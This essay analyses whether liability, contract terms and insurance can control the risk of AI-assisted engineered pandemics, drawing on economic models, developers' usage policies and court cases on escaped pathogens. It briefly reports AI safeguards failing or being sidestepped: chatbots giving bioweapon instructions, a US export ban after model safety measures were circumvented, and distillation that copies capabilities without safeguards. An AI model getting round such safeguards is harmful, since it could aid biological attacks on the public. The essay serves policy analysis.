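# Can liability and contract law manage catastrophic AI-enabled risks such as engineered pandemics?

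## How private law controls risk, and what AI adds to the danger of an engineered pandemic

Private law governs dealings between people and companies, and an injured party enforces it by bringing its own claim. Two of its branches apply to dangerous activities. Tort law covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract and lets the victim claim damages, a sum of money, from whoever committed the wrong. Contract law makes the promises that parties exchange legally enforceable. Liability insurance uses both, because an insurer promises by contract to pay damages that its customer may later owe in tort.

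Economists treat liability and contract law as ways of controlling risk as well as deciding who pays after an accident. A haulage company that must pay for the injuries its lorries cause has a reason to maintain their brakes. It is much less clear whether the same mechanism can control the risk of an engineered pandemic, which starts with a pathogen someone has altered or built. Artificial intelligence (AI) that helps with biological research may make such a pandemic more likely. The cost could exceed any company's assets, and the people who caused it might be dead, out of reach abroad, or never identified.

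### Before and after an accident

Courts decide most accident cases under one of two rules. Under negligence, a person who causes harm pays for it only if he failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability he pays even if he was careful. Negligence is the dominant rule, according to *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008), and courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives. Under both rules, payment comes after the harm, but the prospect of paying affects behaviour beforehand.

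Shavell's basic model shows how. Suppose a company spends an amount x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident does harm worth h. The total expected cost to society is then

x + p(x)h

and the best level of care, x*, is the one that makes this sum smallest. Under strict liability the company pays h whenever an accident happens, so the sum it wants to minimise is the same as society's, and it chooses x* out of self-interest. Under negligence, if the court sets the standard of reasonable care at x*, the company spends exactly that much, because doing so frees it from liability altogether.

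Strict liability and negligence lead companies to carry out different amounts of a risky activity. Even when a company takes the optimal level of care, x*, some risk remains. Under strict liability, the company pays for any resulting harm and counts it as a cost of doing business. Under negligence, a careful company leaves that cost with the victims, so it does more of the activity than it should. For a laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens with every reasonable precaution, the remaining risk could be the larger part of the problem. Shavell notes that the excess activity matters more when the expected harm remaining after due care is greater.

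The parties to a contract set their own rules in advance. An AI company can forbid certain uses in its terms of service. A laboratory can require a client to declare what a sample contains, or to promise to cover any loss the work causes (an indemnity). If one side breaches the contract, the other can sue for the resulting loss. But people outside a contract generally have no rights or duties under it, and nearly everyone harmed by a pandemic would have had no part in the project that started it.

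Insurance brings in another party with its own money at stake. Before a loss, the insurer sets a price and conditions, and may charge less to a customer who installs a safeguard. After a loss, it pays out of the premiums of many customers. Daniel Irowa-Omoregie and Jake Jordan of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, want lawyers and insurers to think through how insurance would apply to biology. They make this proposal in NTI's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* (2026).

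Compensating victims would not by itself justify the expense of lawsuits. Shavell cites estimates that legal fees, the parties' time and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Ordinary accident insurance compensates victims far more cheaply. The case for liability therefore depends heavily on deterrence. Where liability fails to deter, there is little reason to prefer it to an insurance fund.

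### Bargaining over harm

Economists call a cost that an activity imposes on people who have no part in the decision an externality. Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that the parties will settle such costs themselves, without a tax or a prohibition, if they can bargain cheaply and know who holds which rights. His best-known example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's fields. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the cattle destroy $100 of crops a year and a fence costs $60 a year. If the law makes the rancher liable, he builds the fence because it costs less than the damage. If the law leaves the loss with the farmer, she can offer the rancher between $60 and $100 a year to build it, and both gain. The fence is built in either case, and the legal rule decides who pays for it.

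Coase knew that bargaining usually takes time and money, and much of his article explains how the rule a court picks then affects what gets built as well as who pays. Bargaining over the risk of an engineered pandemic would be far harder than bargaining between his rancher and farmer, because billions of people are at risk, they do not know the project exists, and each would be better off letting the others pay for the precaution.

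Bargaining is still possible inside the project, where a few parties, such as an AI model supplier, a DNA manufacturer and a laboratory, can negotiate over who checks what. But a deal that suits all of them can be terrible for everyone else. Liability is one way to correct this. If the companies expect to pay for harm to outsiders, they have a reason to work out which of them can prevent it most cheaply and to write that into their contracts. This depends on whether they are able to pay.

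### When the loss is larger than the company

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed how liability deters injurers who cannot pay for all the harm they cause. A person with $30,000 treats an accident that would make him liable for $100,000 like one that would make him liable for $30,000, since either takes all he has. In the notation above, a company whose assets y are smaller than the harm h minimises x + p(x)y instead of x + p(x)h. It stops spending on care once another dollar would reduce its expected liability by less than a dollar, however much that dollar would save other people.

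The shortfall also distorts the decision whether to engage in the activity at all. Shavell imagines an electricity company with assets of $100 million that is deciding whether to build a nuclear power station that could do billions of dollars of damage. The company may build the station when it should not, because it counts only the first $100 million of the possible loss.

The shortfall would be far larger for a pandemic. In *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus*, the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers (2020) estimated that COVID-19 would cost the United States alone about $16 trillion, or 90% of a year's national output. That total includes $7.6 trillion for lost output, $4.4 trillion for early deaths, $2.6 trillion for lasting damage to survivors' health, and $1.6 trillion for anxiety and depression. Their *Appendix to “The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus”*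 calculates the figure for deaths by multiplying a forecast of 625,000 deaths by $7 million a life, a lower value than the $10 million common in environmental and health policy. Cutler and Summers made their forecast in October 2020, on what they called the optimistic assumption that the country would largely contain the virus by the autumn of 2021, so it serves here only as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

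Suppose, with purely illustrative probabilities, that a company with assets of $1 trillion can spend $2 billion on a precaution that lowers the chance of a $16 trillion pandemic by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution is worth $16 billion to society, eight times its price. But the company can lose no more than its $1 trillion, so the precaution is worth at most $1 billion to the company, which therefore doesn't buy it. The company would need assets of $2 trillion to break even on the purchase. Even $1 trillion is a generous assumption, because a company's market value is largely a forecast of its profits and would collapse once investors learned that it faced a claim of this size.

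That calculation assumes strict liability. Negligence can give a better result. Suppose the chance of the pandemic is 0.3% without the precaution and 0.2% with it. Under strict liability, taking the precaution reduces the company's expected liability by only $1 billion. Under negligence, a company that takes the precaution owes nothing even if the pandemic happens, so it avoids its entire expected liability of $3 billion (0.3% of $1 trillion), and spending $2 billion becomes worthwhile. Shavell proves that, under negligence, injurers begin to take proper care at a level of assets that is below the harm they could do and at which strict liability would still leave them too careless. But the company must expect a court to find afterwards that reasonable care required this precaution, which is hard to count on in a field where practice changes every few months. And if the chance without the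 precaution is below 0.2%, the company's expected liability is less than the $2 billion cost, so it won't take the precaution under negligence either.

Even a company with unlimited assets might be liable for well under $16 trillion, because tort law often does not compensate pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant's own person or property. A restaurant owner who never catches the virus but loses a year's business has suffered this kind of loss. If courts excluded all the lost output in Cutler and Summers's estimate, about $8.5 trillion would remain, and the precaution would be worth $8.5 billion to the company instead of $16 billion. That is still enough to justify the precaution in this example, but it would not justify one that cost $10 billion.

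Companies in this position also have little reason to insure. If the person with $30,000 buys insurance for the full $100,000, 70% of his premium covers losses he would never have had to pay. Shavell shows that a risk-neutral party will buy no insurance when its assets are smaller than the harm, and that a risk-averse one will buy none if its wealth is below some critical level.

A legislature can make insurance compulsory. If insurers could observe their customers' precautions and price accordingly, full cover would restore the incentive to take them. In the example, the company would spend $2 billion on the precaution and its premium would fall by $16 billion. If insurers cannot observe precautions, compulsory insurance weakens the incentive. Shavell (2005) makes the same distinction in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. An insured company loses nothing by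 skimping on something its insurer cannot observe, such as the quality of staff training, whereas an uninsured one at least has its own assets at risk. All this assumes that some insurer could sell a $16 trillion policy.

The 1986 article also covers other remedies, each of which has a drawback. A government can require a minimum level of assets, but this shuts out companies that could easily pay for the expected harm of their work but not for the worst case. Courts can extend liability to a parent company or an employer, which helps if that party has money and some control over the work. The threat of prison can deter people with no assets to lose, though punishment is costly to impose. Safety regulation acts directly on precautions and does not depend on anyone's wealth, but its effectiveness is limited by what the regulator knows, and a company that complies still does not pay for the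 harm that remains.

### Choosing between liability and regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) uses four considerations to decide when a society should rely on lawsuits and when on public rules set in advance: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer would be unable to pay for the harm, how likely the injurer is to escape suit, and what each system costs to run.

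Liability usually has an advantage over regulation in the knowledge it relies on. A company tends to understand its own operations better than an official does, and under strict liability a court needs to know only how much harm there was, not which precautions were sensible. This advantage is weaker with AI and biology. A developer knows its model, but a government may know more about who is trying to obtain a weapon, and may be the only party able to combine reports from several companies. Neither has good data on the probability of a pandemic.

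The origin of an outbreak is hard to prove, so those responsible may escape suit, which is a strong argument against relying on liability. In 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Investigators later plotted where the victims had been and found that the cases lay along a line downwind of a military plant, as the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* recounts. Anthrax seldom passes from one person to another, so the locations of the cases still pointed to the source. With a contagious disease, the first cases may have occurred in another country, long before anyone investigates.

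In principle, courts can raise damages to offset the chance that an injurer escapes liability. Shavell's rule is to multiply damages by 1/q, where q is the probability that the injurer is held liable, so that the expected payment equals the harm. With an even chance of escape, damages double. But the multiplier adds no incentive for a company that ordinary damages would already bankrupt. In the worked example, an even chance of escape halves the precaution's value to the company, from $1 billion to $500 million, and doubling the damages to $32 trillion would not restore any of the lost value.

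Liability does better than regulation on administrative cost. It costs little until harm occurs, while regulators must inspect careful and careless companies alike, year after year. A pandemic would reduce this advantage too, because millions of people would bring claims at once, each with a separate dispute about what caused the loss.

Shavell concludes that the usual practice of leaving ordinary accidents mainly to the courts and directly constraining significant hazards to health or the environment is broadly sensible. A companion article, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), shows that using both liability and regulation generally works better than using either alone. Regulators set imperfect rules because they lack knowledge of the risk, and liability gives imperfect incentives because some injurers cannot pay and others are never sued. Each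 partly makes up for the other's shortcomings. How much liability can help against pandemics depends on how often those responsible would be unable to pay or would escape suit.

### The evidence on AI and biology

AI could add to the danger by letting untrained people do what only specialists could do before, or by letting specialists do what nobody could. Researchers call this increase in a person's ability to do harm "uplift". Most evidence on uplift has come from written tests. On these tests, the best large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, outperform experts on several kinds of biological question. Answering questions about laboratory work is not the same as doing it, though, and early studies of AI's effect on actual laboratory work were few and small.

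The largest test so far is a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone, without instruction, on tasks that together model the construction of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet only (76 people) or the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off (77 people).

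Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI having cut the success rate by three-quarters or raised it to more than two and a half times what it was without AI. Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, and estimated a 1.4-fold improvement with AI on a typical task, again with a wide interval (0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures before they stopped. Yet both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

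The trial could have missed a real benefit to novices from AI. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. Forecasters surveyed by the researchers had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. Hong and colleagues stress that the trial does not describe a worst case. The participants were beginners at prompting as well as at biology, the models date from mid-2025, and newer tools trained for biology make fewer of the errors that held people back. However, the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, so finishing did not show that a participant could carry out a whole project alone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

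Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it is more likely than not that he caused the loss. If AI multiplies a group's success rate by R, then a fraction 1 − 1/R of the successes would not have happened without it. That fraction is about 29% at R = 1.4 and passes one half only when R exceeds 2. A claimant whose only evidence was a figure like R = 1.4 would therefore lose against a developer. A saved conversation showing that a model helped the culprit past an obstacle would be much better evidence, if anyone could obtain it.

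Developers also assess the biological risk of their own models and publish the results. Hong and colleagues cite 2026 publications by OpenAI and Anthropic among their sources for recent models' strong scores on knowledge tests, though they think these scores may overstate how much the models help in a physical laboratory. The company that sells the model generally chooses the tests, runs them, sets the level that counts as dangerous and decides what to publish. Its assessment could overstate the risk, because a knowledge test may exaggerate how much the model helps a novice in the laboratory, or understate it, because a company with a launch date has a motive to read an ambiguous result as safe. The resulting rating is not an independent measurement of danger, but it does record what the company believed when it released the model, which a court would want to know when deciding whether the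 company had taken reasonable care.

The evidence that AI helps specialists is more striking, but also further from any harm. On 6 August 2026 the journal *Science* published a study in which researchers from Stanford and the Arc Institute used AI to design the genomes of 16 functional viruses, the Hindustan Times reports. All 16 infect bacteria, and such viruses may lead to new treatments. The study shows that AI can help design a complete, working virus, but not that it can design one that infects people, let alone spreads among them, or that anyone outside a well-equipped research group could repeat the work.

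The same article describes an experiment in which OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The system tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures in six rounds, and the cost of making a benchmark protein fell from $698 to $422 a gram. People still had to keep the laboratory running. The protein is harmless, and making it more cheaply is not evidence about pathogens. The important fact for liability is that one company's model chose experiments that another company's equipment carried out.

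### A project that passes through three companies

Irowa-Omoregie and Jordan see the same division of labour across AI-assisted biology, in which one company supplies the model, another makes the biological material and a third may run the experiment. The following invented case, used again in later sections, is based on NTI's description. A client has a project that could start a pandemic. He may be an honest researcher who has misjudged the danger, or he may intend harm. He plans the work with an AI developer's general-purpose model, orders DNA from a supplier, and hires a contract laboratory, which runs experiments for outside clients. The laboratory does the bench work, and a pathogen gets out.

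Each company saw only part of what the client was doing. The developer could read the conversations, but many legitimate scientists ask similar questions, and it never learned what the client ordered. The supplier saw the order and the name on it. The laboratory saw samples, instructions and a stated purpose that it could not easily check. The three parts together might have alarmed a competent biologist, even if each might look ordinary alone, but no such person had all three. No contract required the companies to share information.

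Edward You, who joined FBI headquarters in 2008 to work on biosecurity policy, helped prepare the American government's 2010 guidance for companies that sell synthetic DNA. The voluntary guidance asks them to check both the sequence and the customer. He writes in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) that two questions were behind it, what people were ordering and with what intent, and that he and his colleagues did much less with the second. In the example, the best evidence of intent may be on the developer's servers, which the supplier can't see.

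If the victims sue for negligence, each company can argue, perhaps correctly, that it did what others in its trade do. Under strict liability, a court must first decide whose activity was the dangerous one. The client is probably judgment-proof, and a small laboratory nearly so. That leaves the developer, which has the most money but the most remote connection to the release. Its contract with the client may forbid what he did and require him to cover any resulting loss, but he can pay no more than he owns. Many of the victims will live in countries where none of the three companies does business, and a court will have to decide which country should hear the case before any judge considers fault.

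## Contracts: bargaining between AI agents, and the terms AI companies set

Coase's rancher and farmer could strike a deal because there were only two of them and both could see the damage. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who leads frontier policy development at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity, argues that AI could make such deals possible among thousands or millions of people. He says governments regulate fumes and noise largely because the people affected cannot easily find one another, agree terms and enforce them, obstacles that economists call transaction costs. He argues that AI agents, software that acts on a person's behalf, could do most of this work in the background for pennies.

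In Krier's main example, a parent's AI agent knows that the family's child has asthma and sets a high price for diesel vehicles to enter the street. A delivery truck's agent compares this "clean air fee" with the cost of a detour, then either pays or takes the detour. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, every agent on the street lowers its price. A ban on diesel would treat the delivery and the hospital trip alike and pay the residents nothing. Where a payment is too small to be worth suing over, the truck's owner could place money in escrow, to be released automatically when the truck enters the street. Through their agents, ten thousand residents could also form a coalition against a factory within moments and name a single price for its emissions. Krier leaves existing law and democratic politics to decide whether residents start with a right to clean air or drivers with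 a right to pollute.

Krier does not extend the argument to catastrophe. Someone who intends to release a pathogen "is not a market participant to be bargained with", he writes, and agents can do little to stop such a person. Protecting people from violence is the state's first job. Bargaining also depends on the state, since a court must make the truck's owner pay if he refuses. If technology gave one person a simple method for making a devastating pathogen, Krier thinks the state should forbid its use outright rather than let anyone put a price on it.

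### Could agents price the risk of a pandemic?

Krier's exception covers malicious clients, but an honest researcher who has misjudged the danger might be willing to bargain. Suppose his project has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a pandemic that costs the United States $16 trillion, the estimate for COVID-19 given earlier. The expected loss is $16 million, or just under five cents for each of about 340 million Americans. Lawyers couldn't negotiate that many five-cent deals, but AI agents representing each person might. The laboratory would then pay the $16 million or drop the project. Requiring payment before any harm occurs avoids the judgment-proof problem, because the laboratory doesn't need $16 trillion in assets.

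This is about the strongest case for the idea, and it depends on a probability that nobody knows. If the true chance is one in ten thousand, the right price is $1.6 billion, a hundred times as much. Agents can exchange estimates faster than people can, but that doesn't give them data on an event with almost no history. Bargaining also requires the laboratory to announce its project. Residents can see a truck driving down their street, but pathogen work happens indoors, and a researcher who believes it is safe has little reason to ask the public's permission.

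Consent is also difficult to obtain because the risk of a pandemic falls on everyone. A truck can avoid the one street whose residents refuse every offer, but a project that risks a pandemic cannot avoid the people who object, so either a single refusal blocks it or somebody overrules the refusal. Krier's remedies for holdouts suit homeowners facing a property developer: they can pool their agents in a club that makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer, or pay a tax on whatever price they claim. A club that accepted a pandemic risk would be acting as a legislature, because it would bind people who had never joined, including children and anyone without an agent. Paying people later cannot make up for the missing consent either. Workers in dangerous jobs accept small risks of death for money, but they agree beforehand, and no sum paid afterwards compensates someone who has died.

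Easier bargaining would also help the client. A commenter on Krier's essay objects that some transaction costs are useful because overcoming them reveals something about a person. The commenter's example is job applications, which AI now lets people tailor and send in bulk. Similarly, an agent could approach fifty contract laboratories overnight and find the client the one that asks the fewest questions.

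Krier's proposal looks more promising inside the project, where the AI developer, the DNA supplier and the laboratory each hold part of the evidence. Their AI agents could compare each client's declarations with their orders more cheaply than any human compliance department could. Krier suggests protecting privacy with zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. But a client with something to hide won't want the comparison, and a company that insists on it may lose honest customers to a competitor that doesn't.

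### The terms of Anthropic and OpenAI

The contracts now in use are mostly standard forms, which customers accept by clicking a button or by using the service. Anthropic and OpenAI, both frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models), ban biological weapons but draw the line in different places. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits using its models to design, make or acquire such weapons, or to modify a biological agent to adjust its lethality, transmissibility or resistance to treatment. The ban on modification does not mention motive, so a researcher with no intent to cause harm could also break it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) bar "weapons development, procurement, or use". A researcher trying to understand a virus is not developing a weapon, so to restrict that work OpenAI might have to rely on another rule, such as its ban on circumventing safeguards.

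Anthropic also has rules for customers who let a model run equipment that handles hazardous biological materials without a person approving each action. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time, and the equipment must enforce its own safety limits whatever commands the model sends.

Anthropic and OpenAI both limit what they can owe a customer. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the contract for businesses, neither side owes the other more than the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and neither can claim indirect losses such as lost profits. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement has the same cap but lifts it for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. If the law allows Anthropic's cap, a laboratory that pays the company $2,000 a month could recover at most $24,000, even if a model's bad advice led it to contaminate its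 building.

The caps do not apply to indemnities. A customer who breaks the usage policy must defend Anthropic against any third-party claim related to that use, and pay any judgment. OpenAI requires similar protection, which also covers claims over applications the customer builds with its service. Both companies indemnify business customers against claims of intellectual property infringement, and OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) extend this protection to the output of its models. Neither company's indemnity covers claims for injury or disease. Developers evidently will accept liability above the usual cap when customers care enough about a risk, as businesses do about copyright suits, but the people a pandemic would kill have no representative in the negotiation.

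Suspension is the developers' strongest power. Anthropic may suspend a customer as soon as it reasonably believes the customer is breaking the usage policy, and it owes nothing for the resulting losses. OpenAI may suspend a customer for violating its agreement or policies, without notice if necessary. Neither company has to go to court or show that anyone was harmed.

### Vetted access for biologists

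Broad restrictions on biology can block useful work, because someone developing a vaccine may ask the same questions as someone developing a weapon. Developers also run classifiers, automatic filters that block some of these questions no matter who asks. Two companies let certain biologists apply for wider access under contracts that set conditions on it.

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, in April 2026, at first only for approved businesses in the United States. To qualify, an organisation had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict access to approved users (The Decoder, *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*). OpenAI admitted customers outside the United States in June (Tech Times, *GPT-Rosalind Drug Discovery Update*, 2026), and in October it offered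 sponsored access to academic laboratories that apply for it (OpenAI, *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*). The company treats this vetting as a safety measure. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), a safety report on a later version, lists "trust-based access" among the model's safeguards.

OpenAI may grant a partner an exception to its ordinary bans, usually in writing. Under contract law, the exception covers only that partner, the approved use and the stated conditions. A laboratory with permission to design vaccine proteins exceeds that permission if it starts work on making a virus more transmissible. OpenAI can then withdraw access without having to argue about how dangerous the work is.

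Anthropic can relax its filters for vetted biologists without exempting them from its prohibitions. Its Life Sciences Verification Program offers approved users "adjusted safeguards", and its call for research on rare diseases told applicants that projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers might qualify for exemptions. But scientists in its AI for Science programme, which provides free use of its standard models, get no exemption from the Usage Policy. The programme's published rules also require them to go through a biosecurity assessment.

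How well these terms work depends on what the company can find out about its customers. Anthropic's business customers must cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify who they are and how they use the service. This does not amount to a right to audit, which would let the developer inspect a laboratory's records or premises, though a vetted-access agreement could include one. OpenAI's standard agreement has an audit clause, but it entitles customers to see reports on OpenAI's own security.

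Stricter vetting does not always come with more liability for the developer. OpenAI first released GPT-Rosalind, its specialist biology model, as a research preview, and the company's standard agreement disclaims all liability for previews and other test versions. Unless a customer negotiated better terms, OpenAI therefore initially accepted less liability for GPT-Rosalind than for its ordinary products.

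### The client, the supplier and the laboratory

In the earlier example, a client plans his project with a developer's model, orders DNA from a supplier and hires a contract laboratory. If the developer notices a series of worrying questions, it can ask him what the work is for and suspend his account the same day, which is a quicker remedy than anyone else in the example has. But the client keeps the answers he already has, and the supplier and the laboratory carry on with his orders, because nothing in their contracts depends on his standing with the developer.

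A developer could warn the people a customer endangers. OpenAI's terms allow it, but don't require it, to share information about abusive content once it has suspended or terminated the customer, if sharing is reasonably necessary to protect a third party. *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, reports that OpenAI suspended the accounts involved without notifying the authorities. That summary was written by a machine, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI did. Anthropic's business terms treat whatever a customer types as confidential. Anthropic may share it with staff and advisers who need it, or where the law requires disclosure, but the confidentiality section makes no exception for warning people in danger.

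The developer can also sue the client for breach of contract, though it loses almost nothing before a pathogen is released. An ordinary dispute under Anthropic's terms goes to arbitration after a 45-day attempt at settlement, by which time a contagious pathogen could have spread to several continents. Anthropic can avoid that delay by seeking equitable relief, a court order that makes someone do or stop doing something. A judge might readily order the client to stop using the model, but an order to stop the experiment is harder to base on a contract for software. OpenAI has a better argument for such an order because its restrictions also cover what a customer does with the model's answers.

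After a release, the victims cannot enforce the usage policy, even though it protects people like them, because they never signed the contract. For the same reason, the 12-month cap does not limit their tort claims. If they win, the developer can seek indemnity from the client, but the client could probably pay little of it.

A large pharmaceutical company's indemnity would be worth far more. It could give the company, which knows the experiment best, a strong reason to be careful, but it could also weaken the developer's incentive to be careful. Anthropic cannot claim the indemnity to the extent that the case arises from its own fraud, wilful misconduct, breach of contract or violation of law, but this list does not include negligence. The customer might therefore have to pay for a disaster that Anthropic's carelessness helped cause, unless a court or arbitrator counted negligence as a violation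 of law.

The supplier and the laboratory cannot enforce the developer's terms either, but they can write their own. A supplier can make each sale conditional on checks of the customer. A laboratory can reserve the right to stop work and destroy samples if the client has misdescribed them. This may be the most valuable clause in the example, because the laboratory has physical possession of the pathogen.

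### Models that anyone can download

A developer can cut off a customer only if the developer, or a company answerable to it, controls the computers that run the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, the numerical values that training produced, so anyone can download and run the model. The licence may still forbid using it for biological weapons, but the developer has no account to suspend and cannot read the conversations, so it may learn of a breach only after an outbreak, if at all.

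A company that has released a model openly cannot recall the files. An open licence can also override a contractual duty to delete software. OpenAI's terms require customers to delete software installed on their own machines when the contract ends, but if part of it carries an open-source licence, any wider rights in that licence prevail for that part. Someone could also use a closed model's answers to train another model. OpenAI forbids customers to build substitutes for its models this way, partly because the copying can transfer capabilities without the safeguards. Because the ban is a contract term, its usefulness depends on OpenAI's ability to detect a breach and enforce the term against whoever committed it.

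Competition weakens contractual control even among closed models. Krier notes that users who find one provider's rules too strict can go to another, which he welcomes because it pushes providers to serve their users. But one developer's refusal to help with pathogen work achieves little if a rival will sell similar help on looser terms. Krier therefore puts the ban on bioweapons in public law, which no provider or user can contract out of. Governments can also act against a model itself. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic launches Claude Science for pharma researchers* reports that the United States banned exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after finding a way around their safety measures. Anthropic later said that the government had lifted the ban, amid reports of extra guardrails.

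Someone who runs an open-weight model on rented computers still has a contract with the rental company, which can set its own conditions. A user with their own hardware has no such contract, but they still need DNA and somewhere to do the experiment, so a supplier or laboratory may turn them away. The protection a closed developer's contract adds depends on how much more its model can do for them than the best one they can download, and any new release can change that gap.

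## Escaped pathogens in court: foot-and-mouth disease, the anthrax letters and COVID-19

People who catch a disease that escaped from a laboratory usually have no contract with the laboratory, so they have to sue in tort. The closest precedents for a claim over an AI-assisted pandemic concern the foot-and-mouth virus, the anthrax mailed in the United States in 2001, and the virus that causes COVID-19, none of which involved AI.

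### Foot-and-mouth disease at Pirbright

Laboratories at Pirbright in Surrey have studied foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious infection of cattle, sheep and pigs, for more than half a century. In late 1959 or early 1960, a virus brought there from Africa allegedly escaped and infected nearby cattle. Farnham and Guildford had to cancel their livestock markets, according to Insurance Times' *Many businesses directly affected cannot claim compensation*, and two auctioneering firms sued the research institute for lost business.

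In *Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute*, the judge, Widgery (1966), considered who else suffers in such an outbreak. Farmers cannot move their cattle to market, hauliers have no animals to carry, dairymen may run short of milk, and feed merchants lose sales. He said the scale of these consequences must not deprive the auctioneers of any right they had, but he held that they had none. The institute owed a duty of care to the owners of cattle, because the virus could injure their property, but not to the auctioneers, who had lost only income. The auctioneers also relied on *Rylands v Fletcher*, which imposes strict liability for dangerous things that escape from someone's land. The summary in Lloyd's Law Reports' *Weller & Co. v. Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1965) records that Widgery confined that rule to direct consequences too.

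Foot-and-mouth virus escaped from Pirbright again in the summer of 2007. According to the official review, *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007* (Anderson, 2008), the virus most likely leaked from drainage pipes into the soil, and vehicles then carried it off the site to somewhere near a farm. The government-funded Institute for Animal Health shared the drains with Merial, a private vaccine manufacturer. The disease reached eight premises in south-east England, and officials slaughtered 2,160 animals. But the government banned the movement of livestock throughout Great Britain and the European Union stopped British exports, so farmers in Scotland and Wales lost money although none of their animals caught the disease. Defra, the government department responsible for farming, put its own costs at £47 million and the livestock industry's at £100 million.

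Fourteen farmers sued the Institute, Merial and Defra, which had licensed the work. Seven had lost animals to culling. The other seven had lost none, but could not sell or export their stock and had to keep feeding it. All three defendants asked the High Court to dismiss the claims without a trial.

The court dismissed the claims of the second seven in March 2009. Old Square Chambers, whose barristers represented the Institute, sets out the judge's reasoning in *D Pride & Partners v. Institute for Animal Health* (2009). For the hearing, he assumed that the Institute or Merial had been negligent. Most of the farmers' losses were pure economic loss, and he followed *Weller* in excluding them. Some were arguably physical, because an animal kept too long on the farm may grow too fat or too thin to slaughter at its best. He excluded these as well, because the government's restrictions, not the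 virus, had caused them. He reasoned that if farmers could recover for the effects of the restrictions, so could every haulier, slaughterhouse and auctioneer in the country. The farmers' claims under *Rylands v Fletcher* and in private nuisance, the tort of interfering with a neighbour's use of land, also failed.

The seven farmers with culled animals recovered everything they claimed. In August 2008 the Institute and Merial had offered to pay them as if they had won, without admitting liability. The farmers' solicitors insisted on an admission, but the two sides settled without one on the last working day before the hearing, on confidential terms. Tugendhat (2009), a later judgment on costs in *D Pride & Partners v Institute for Animal Health & Ors*, ordered these seven farmers to pay the legal costs that the Institute and Merial had incurred since the offer lapsed. It ordered the other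 seven farmers to pay costs as well. The first instalments of the three defendants' costs came to £820,000, and nobody appealed.

Lawyers disagreed about the result. A commentary on Mondaq (2009) called it reassuring for liability insurers, while a writer for FarmingUK complained that the judge had put policy ahead of the justice of the case. Apart from the fear of endless claims, there is an economic argument for the rule. When British farmers cannot export lamb, foreign farmers sell more, so part of the British loss is somebody else's gain. But the extra feed and the wasted animals were real losses, and after *Weller* a laboratory at Pirbright had little reason to count them when deciding how much to spend on its drains.

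If the pathogen in the running example escaped from the contract laboratory and spread in England, the people who fell ill would be in the position of the farmers whose herds were culled. A healthy restaurant owner whom the government ordered to close would be in the position of the other claimants, and would lose in court both because the loss was financial and because a public order caused it.

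### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to news organisations and two American senators. Twenty-two people fell ill, five of whom died. The first to die was Robert Stevens, a photo editor at a tabloid publisher in Florida. His widow, Maureen Stevens, sued the United States and Battelle, a private research institute, alleging that both had guarded anthrax carelessly. She claimed that the anthrax in the letters came from the army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland or from another facility that the army had supplied.

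The government replied that it had no duty to protect a stranger from a crime by a person it did not control. A federal appeals court found no clear answer in Florida law, so it asked the state's supreme court whether a laboratory that handles "ultra-hazardous" materials must take reasonable care to stop an outsider or a thief from obtaining and releasing them.

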